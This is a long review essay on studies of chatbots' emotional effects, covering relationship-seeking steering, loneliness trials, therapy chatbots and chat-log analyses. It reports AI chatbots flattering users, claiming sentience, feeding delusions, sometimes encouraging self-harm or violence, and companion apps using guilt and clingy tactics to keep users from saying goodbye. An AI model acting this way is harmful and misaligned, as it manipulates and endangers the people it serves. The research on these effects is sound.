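In the most detailed trial so far, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to vary a single chatbot trait by degrees (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The trait was relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

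A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, known as activations. A steering vector v is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at λ = 1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues found v using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoidant ones more likely. They then applied v to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

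Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can persuade a model to drop such an instruction. In simulated tests, a request to change style halfway through a conversation moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot also seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger, and hardly less coherent.

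Still, the vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Warmth training has a similar side effect. Some of the results below may therefore be responses to flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

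### Why attachment peaked at a moderate dose

People found the chatbot most engaging at about λ = 0.5. Their attachment to it, tendency to see it as a friend and intention to seek AI companionship in future also peaked there. All of these were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when robots look almost human. A chatbot that shows a lot of emotion, or claims experiences it can't have had, may remind people that it isn't human. This explanation is plausible but untested. It is unlikely that high doses simply made the chatbot incoherent, given the results of the preliminary study.

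Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. A company that made its chatbot slightly warmer with each release, and kept each change that users liked, would move towards λ = 0.5 and then stop, reaching the level that produces the most attachment even if it never measured attachment.

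### Less pleasure, more distress at parting

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (those with λ above zero) as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People had grown slightly bored with the relationship-seeking versions and had grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Companies often train on ratings of single conversations, which would overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month.

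Attachment, however, grew over the month. Each Friday, Kirk and colleagues measured what they call separation distress by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with warmer versions, but this widened the gap between the warmest and coldest versions by less than 4 points over the month. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

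Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have more). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy. By this measure, 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, because their separation distress rose over the month while liking fell.

The share of people who showed both more separation distress and less liking is less alarming than it sounds. Separation distress rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both by chance. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more person ended up in the dependency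 group. The figure was one in 11 when comparing emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

### How far this supports settling

This is some of the best evidence that an effect of a chatbot can build up over time. A growing desire to use a chatbot could keep people coming back even when it no longer benefits them much. People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month were also 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

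The results fall well short of showing a stable state. Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. This might be sadness at a goodbye, as at the end of a holiday friendship, rather than a craving that builds up every week. The main trial also ended when the conversations did, so it can't show how long the distress lasted. A stable state would have to persist through some disturbance, and the trial didn't include one.

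In emotional conversations, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit shrank over the month, as it does in the toy model when people get used to the system's tone. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had changed a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). In a general population, then, a month of daily chats with a warm chatbot has almost no effect on emotional health. A few people could still have got much worse without changing the average noticeably.

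The topic mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may not have harmed them, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people might have spent the time on something better for them. They didn't randomise people between the two studies, so the comparison with single-session users is weaker than the others.

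### Games, diaries and strangers

In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, every participant talked to a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatbot use with a non-social activity. For three weeks, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health (a score for how satisfied people are with their social lives) or relationships.

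This null result is much less precise than Kirk and colleagues'. Only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size will usually miss differences smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. This trial would very probably have missed an effect as small as the one in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

One difference was that, after one week and again after two, people in the Replika group wanted someone to talk to more than people in the games group did (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). This could mean that the chatbot left people wanting company or that it reminded them how pleasant company is. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

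Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Measured social health showed no such link. Nobody randomised how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who are enthusiastic about a chatbot may say nicer things about it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for anyone who tries them, but people who seek out a companion may react differently from people paid to use one.

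*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes a seven-day study in which participants who sent a chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. This is the opposite of the pattern in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but it has the same weakness, because participants chose how much to write and those who were enjoying the week may have had more to say.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept the journal, although they felt less negative straight after each chat. Sam's messages contained more empathy than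 the fellow students' messages.

The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li and colleagues suspect that giving support matters as well as receiving it. A fellow student can also invite someone to lunch, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because each pair had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Few of the students were very lonely at the start, so a chatbot might do more for someone who has nobody to text.

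In these trials, researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot, whereas in daily life people decide for themselves. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Among the 944 people in the final sample, only those who had preferred AI rated its support as better than a person's.

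But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a person. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people with OpenAI, apparently the same trial that Fang and colleagues report. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. So a chatbot can change where people go for comfort while their loneliness stays about the same. If this continues for long enough, people could keep the habit of turning to chatbots without any lasting change in their mood.

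### Taking the user's side

Sycophantic chatbots can affect their users' relationships more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Some got a sycophantic version that took their side, and others got one that was more willing to question them. After one conversation, people with the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

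This is close to an incentive to influence, but with real people instead of simulated ones. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would favour the sycophantic version, which leaves more quarrels unresolved. A person who has fallen out with a friend might then have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The experiment covers only the first part of this process. It measured what people intended to do about the conflict, but didn't check whether they made up or track their moods.

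### Therapy chatbots

The strongest evidence that chatbots improve people's moods comes from chatbots built for treatment. Many of them use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts and to take up activities again. In an early trial, students who used the CBT chatbot Woebot for two weeks had a larger drop in depression than students who only received information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

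*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 randomised trials with 6,089 people. By the end of treatment, the programs had reduced both depression and anxiety by 0.29 standard deviations more than the control conditions had. Most of the long-term effects were not significant. The benefit for depression at follow-up was significant, at 0.16 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26), while the benefit for anxiety was 0.08 and not significant. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis as finding no significant long-term effects on either, which is wrong for depression.

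Only half of these trials tested chatbots in the usual sense. The others used animated characters, virtual reality or avatars. The search for trials also ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A newer analysis is closer to the question. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 trials of CBT chatbots in adults who already had symptoms:

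| Benefit over controls, in standard deviations | End of treatment | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The results vary widely between trials, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, largely because many of the trials had a high risk of bias. The anxiety result is especially uncertain, because *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled eight trials for anxiety and found a benefit of only 0.03. Its ten trials for depression gave a benefit of 0.40, which is broadly consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that these chatbots help with low mood.

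This is evidence against the general claim of direction, because these chatbots respond to people in a low mood and improve their mood. He and colleagues also found larger effects on depression in trials of programs that responded empathically or tailored themselves to the user. Adaptation to emotion may therefore be part of what helps, though these programs probably differed from the rest in other ways too. Their designers aimed to reduce symptoms, whereas the designers of a companion app may aim for longer conversations.

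In both analyses, a little over half of the benefit for depression remained at follow-up. If low mood and good mood were both stable states, people whom treatment had moved from one to the other should have stayed well or kept improving. If everyone had a single baseline mood and the chatbot only kept them above it during treatment, the benefit should have disappeared once treatment stopped. The partial decline fits a mixture of the two, but it also fits people who learned a skill and slowly stopped using it. The decline may not be real, because many trials had no follow-up and those that did may differ from the rest.

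Most older therapy chatbots followed scripts, so trials of them are weak evidence about language models that write their own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group than in a group on a waiting list, and the difference remained at eight weeks. But participants could keep using Therabot during the second four weeks, so the trial didn't test what happens after people stop. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they aren't getting the treatment.

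### What the trials compared

The choice of control group limits what each trial can establish. These are the trials and analyses that cover two weeks of use or more and report the relevant details:

| Trial | People | Length of use | Groups compared | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Text or two voices; three types of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use |
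| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | 14 days without AI or 1 day | Loneliness, social contact, emotional state |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Five doses of relationship-seeking; two topics; memory or none | Mood, attachment, emotional and social health |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health |
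| Li and colleagues, in Petrova | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Loneliness, mood |
| He and colleagues (32 trials) | 6,089 people | Mostly several weeks | Treatment program or waiting list, information or other care | Depression, anxiety, distress, well-being |
| Gong and colleagues (29 trials) | Adults with symptoms | Varied | CBT chatbot or waiting list, usual care or other activity | Depression, anxiety |

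Only Kirk and colleagues compared a chatbot with a close copy that adapted less. In their trial, half of the chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations, including the user's emotions, and instructions to use them. Participants noticed the difference, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory didn't affect how engaging the chatbot was or users' emotional health, and it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend. This is fairly good evidence that adapting through memory has little effect on general users over one month. Both versions could still respond to mood within a conversation.

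None of these trials retrained a chatbot on its participants' reactions, so they can't show how a chatbot affects people once it has learned from their reactions.

### From people to AI and back

One experiment did include training. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied how people judge emotion in faces. (Sharot also worked on the web-browsing studies.) The experiment had three steps:

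1. People saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. The groups were balanced overall, but people answered "more sad" about 53% of the time.
2. A neural network learned from these answers. It answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.
3. New participants made the same judgements, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over the course of the experiment, their own judgements went from about 50% "more sad" to about 56%.

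The network exaggerated the bias because exaggeration made its predictions more accurate. If people say "more sad" 53% of the time, a network that can't tell the faces apart at all does best by predicting "more sad" every time, which matches people's answers in 53% of cases. A network that can partly tell the faces apart will do this only for the groups that it can't classify clearly, so its bias falls between people's bias and always predicting "more sad". This kind of amplification can happen even if the network isn't rewarded for engagement or for changing anyone.

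The third step shows that people can absorb such a bias. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's, their judgements did not drift in this way, partly because those answers were less biased. The experiment ran the loop only once. Retraining the network on the new participants' answers might have made the bias grow again or level off.

These participants learned to see slightly more sadness in strangers' faces, but nobody tested whether they felt sadder themselves. The result applies more directly to how an affect-adaptive system detects emotion. If the people who label its training data slightly overestimate sadness, the system may overestimate it much more and offer sympathy to users who feel fine.

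## Deployed chatbots: conversation logs and long-term studies

Most of the chatbot trials lasted a month or less, but some people choose a chatbot themselves and keep talking to it for years. Their conversation logs show how people and chatbots react to each other, and repeated surveys of the same people can show whether their feelings change. Both are worse than trials at establishing causes, but they include very heavy users and people whose use has gone badly wrong.

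### Who follows whom

*Illusions of Intimacy*, by Chu, Gerard and colleagues, measured mirroring in more than 30,000 screenshots of companion-app chats that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An AI model turned each screenshot into text and labelled who wrote each message. The researchers joined consecutive messages from the same side into one turn and paired each user turn with the chatbot's next reply. Another model then scored every turn between 0 and 1 for each of eight emotions, such as joy, sadness and anger.

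The strongest emotion in a user's turn was also the strongest in the chatbot's reply far more often than expected by chance. The mix of all eight emotions was also fairly similar, with an average score of 0.46, where 1 means an identical mix. The team tested whether this average differed from zero, which is too easy a test because scores that can't be negative usually come out above zero even for unrelated messages. In a better test, the course of emotions over a dialogue matched more closely between real pairs of users and chatbots than between random pairs.

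Chatbots mirrored pleasant feelings more than unpleasant ones. For each point of joy users expressed, joy in the replies rose by 0.33 points, compared with 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users and less anger and disgust, but also more sadness. In the toy model, this looks like a fairly cheerful tone with weak mirroring, which would lift a gloomy person's resting mood.

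Chu and colleagues also examined emotional spikes, meaning the first user turn in a dialogue that scored above 0.5 for an emotion. They compared the score of the next reply with the chatbots' average for that emotion. Replies scored above average after spikes in all eight emotions, which the team describes as escalation. But a reply can score above average and still be much milder than the message it answers. In a made-up example where chatbots average 0.05 for anger, a reply that scores 0.2 after a user's message scores 0.8 is four times as angry as usual but only a quarter as angry as the user. So this test can't show whether chatbots do the exaggerated mirroring that drags people down in the toy model.

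The matching mainly shows chatbots following users, because the turn-by-turn comparisons pair each user's turn with the reply after it. Testing whether users follow chatbots would have required pairing each reply with the user's next turn. In a separate check of which side first scored above 0.5, users led in seven of the eight emotions. Chatbots also played along with users' sexual and violent language in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, although the automatic labels behind this estimate agreed with human ones only 61% of the time.

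These screenshots have a median of five turns, which leaves little time for a person's mood to change, and people tend to post their strangest chats. So the study provides evidence about g, the strength of the mirroring, but very little about B, how strongly the chatbot's tone influences the person's mood.

### A small group of emotional users

Companies can see whole conversations instead of screenshots. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. No human read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who talked to ChatGPT by voice with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day.

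Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged signs of emotion three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. This may be because people choose to speak when they want company, since assigning people to voice in the four-week trial had no significant effect on their loneliness or dependence.

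The accompanying survey found smaller differences. Among its 4,076 respondents, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. But only a minority of either group considered it a friend. OpenAI offered the survey through a pop-up on its website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people who spoke to ChatGPT most.

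If emotional use is concentrated in a few people, we can learn little about them from average effects. For example, a chatbot that worsened the emotional health of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest would lower the average by 0.01 standard deviations. That is well within the margin of error of even the large British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots.

### Logs of delusional spirals

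The most extreme cases are people who became convinced of outlandish ideas over long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their family's. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average had about 82, so some must have been extremely long.

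A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels agreed with the human majority in 78% of the cases the team checked. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

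In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic replies may well have kept people talking, but people who already intended to talk for a long time might also have been more likely to send romantic messages.

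The chatbots' responses to crises were inconsistent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in a little over half of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. (One passage in the paper gives 17%, which is probably a mix-up with the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

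Everyone in this study had been harmed, so there is no comparison group. GPT-4o may have flattered millions of other people just as much without any of them believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The two-way model that Mehta, Moore and colleagues fitted to chat logs, probably from the same 19 people, goes further by estimating how much the user and the chatbot each sustain the delusional content, but it can't explain why these people spiralled into delusion and others didn't.

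### How often ordinary conversations go the same way

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for milder versions of the same pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether any of this has happened, so the study mostly measures the potential for it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

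Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations every day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude might distort someone's beliefs. In one group of conversations, users said they suspected someone was watching them, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the users returned with a more elaborate version of the suspicion. Most of the groups of conversations with potential for distorted beliefs escalated like this, although conversations that end badly tend to look like escalations in hindsight. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user shows the same pattern.

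The rates were higher when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or reliant on it. The Claude study does not show that the model targeted these users, as a chatbot in the training experiments learned to do with gullible users. The rates could be higher because people in situations such as a painful divorce ask more questions to which a sycophantic answer could do damage. The same model also rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm, so misreading a transcript could have affected both ratings.

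The finding most relevant to training is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which scores replies during training, also sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more of this potential, even though Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. So the incentive in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, exists in a deployed product too.

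Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They don't know whether this was because new models came out around then, different kinds of people gave feedback, or users came to trust AI with more personal matters. Because they rated each conversation separately, they also couldn't tell whether the same people kept coming back in a worse state.

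### What companion apps do at goodbye

The end of a conversation is a useful place to look for an incentive to influence users, because they want to leave and the company may earn more if they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did in 11% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and more often in longer ones.

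The team then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. These are the shares of manipulative replies:

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
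| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and about 31% for all six. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues take its 0% rate as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour.

Chai's low rate doesn't fit a simple explanation in which training for engagement produces clingy farewells. Chai's owner selected replies by predicting whether the user would write again, yet its chatbots were the least manipulative of the five commercial ones. The app may have been using a different scoring model by then. Some of the tactics may instead come from fiction. Several of these apps offer role-play with millions of invented characters, and a chatbot whose character grabs the user's arm could be imitating a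 scene from a romance novel.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied in one of six ways, which the team assigned at random, and people could either leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes:

| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
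| "I need you" | 0.9 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 |

All five tactics worked, and random assignment means they caused the difference. Enjoyment didn't seem to be why people stayed. Statistically, curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the last reply, and anger for part of the extra messages after all five. But the team measured these feelings only after the conversation, so people may have inferred that they were curious from the fact that they had stayed.

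The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. Measures of conversation length therefore include messages from people who are trying to leave.

These tactics may not benefit companies in the long run. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. A company that selected replies to maximise minutes per session would favour these tactics, but one that selected replies to maximise retention might not. Conversation length and retention also diverged in Chai's tests.

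### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Five minutes of irritation at a clingy chatbot is very different from a lasting emotional state. Heavy users are lonelier than other people on average, but chatbot use may not be the cause. Lonely people may be more likely to start using chatbots (self-selection), or people may use them more once they become lonelier (reverse causation).

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, repeatedly surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. With several answers from each person, researchers can compare people with their own past instead of with each other, so fixed differences between people don't affect the comparison. They can also check whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

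Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. The study had 2,149 participants and four surveys, each covering the preceding four months. At any one survey, 26 to 30% of people reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the answers differed:

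| Measure | Were lonelier people using chatbots more four months later? | Were people who used chatbots more lonelier four months later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

On both measures, loneliness comes before chatbot use, so at least part of the link runs from loneliness to chatbot use. Whether chatbots also make people lonelier depends on the measure.

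One possible reason is that the broader measure is more stable. If a person's score barely changes between February and June, a small effect of chatbot use could go unnoticed. The two may also measure different things. Someone could see as many friends as before and still feel increasingly cut off from them.

The single question may have created an effect that isn't real, because one answer on one day is only a rough guide to how someone felt over four months. Suppose a woman has become very lonely and is using a chatbot every night, but she fills in the February survey after a pleasant weekend and reports only mild isolation. In June she is just as lonely and reports it accurately. In the data, her heavy chatbot use is followed by a rise in loneliness, although neither her use nor her loneliness changed. A broader measure with several questions is less prone to this error.

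Events that change both loneliness and chatbot use could also create a misleading link between the two. Folk and Dunn asked about some of these events, including breakups and moving house, and found that they weren't followed by more chatbot use. That makes these events a less likely explanation, but the list would not have included a depression that builds up slowly. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

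If both links are real, loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, much like low mood and negative web pages in Kelly and Sharot's studies. The loop is probably weak for most people, since average social use of chatbots didn't change significantly over the year. A strong loop would have raised that average, unless it affected only a few people or others were losing interest at the same time.

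### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) examined the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first mentioned the app, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The study compared the changes in their posts with those of similar people who hadn't mentioned Replika. After the first mention, the Replika users wrote more about relationships, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

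This method subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. In a made-up example, if signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Lasting differences between people who chose Replika and people who didn't don't bias the estimate, because each person's earlier posts already reflect them. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without Replika.

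The team's own interviews with 18 users of AI companions give a reason to doubt this. Many had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. If someone downloads Replika in the week their marriage ends, matching on earlier posts can't separate the effects of the app from those of the breakup. So Aalto University's description of the study as "causal" seems too strong, though the study covers a year before and a year after, much longer than any of the trials.

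### Who seems to do badly

Differences between users may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 people who used Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chats. Overall, more intense use went with higher well-being, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. People who told the chatbot more about sensitive matters also had lower well-being.

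The donated chats suggest that surveys understate emotional use. Under 12% of participants said they used the app mainly for companionship, but about half described the chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats were mainly about emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may not be typical users, but a study that sorts users by their stated motives could still misclassify many.

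Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were among the factors that did. One of the researchers says that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey doesn't establish this. Its published description mentions no second round, and without one the survey can't show whether users became lonelier. Distressed people may also use chatbots more because they have more to disclose, and people with few friends may do so because they have more free evenings.

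*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes an explanation that could reconcile these results: the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user already has. Some people end up better off, some worse and some much the same. The toy model produces this pattern when the chatbot exaggerates moods strongly enough to create two stable states. Studies that report averages would have trouble detecting it, because the gains would cancel the losses. But people's moods would drift further apart over time, which researchers with repeated surveys, including Folk and Dunn, could test for. So far, the evidence is what people remember about their own relationships, and the explanation requires chatbots to exaggerate moods more than those in the Reddit screenshots appear to.

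### When the company changes the chatbot

Companies occasionally change a chatbot for everyone overnight. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) explains that the date of such an update doesn't depend on any individual's mood, so if many users' feelings change suddenly just afterwards, the update is the likely cause. Researchers can therefore study the update as a natural experiment.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study by De Freitas and colleagues of how users reacted to two chatbot updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Users found it colder than GPT-4o, and it reportedly flattered them less. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.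 The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

Many people wrote as though they had lost someone, describing the chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". Among posts expressing this loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The team had no clinical assessments, so these posts show signs of distress but can't establish a diagnosis.

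The jump in negative posts is hard to convert into a number of unhappy people, because an update also changes who posts. If 130 of 1,000 posts were negative before the Replika update, and contented users kept writing exactly as before, about 530 negative posts afterwards would raise the share to 38%. Those posts could have come from hundreds of newly unhappy people or from a few dozen posting repeatedly. Replika users on Reddit also tend to use the app more than most users do.

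Still, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can strongly affect some people's feelings. The distress also fits the definition of emotional dependence, since it appeared when the chatbot they relied on was no longer there. By contrast, the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' trial felt no worse on average, but most of them had been using it for work.

The updates are weaker evidence of whether the old chatbots had been good for people, because people miss partners who treated them badly as well as kind friends. GPT-5 was reportedly cooler, but it also flattered users less, so a change that was in their interest may have upset some users. The study covers only 30 days of posts, so it can't show whether the distress lasted and doesn't test the claim about settling.

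### Attachment, addiction or neither

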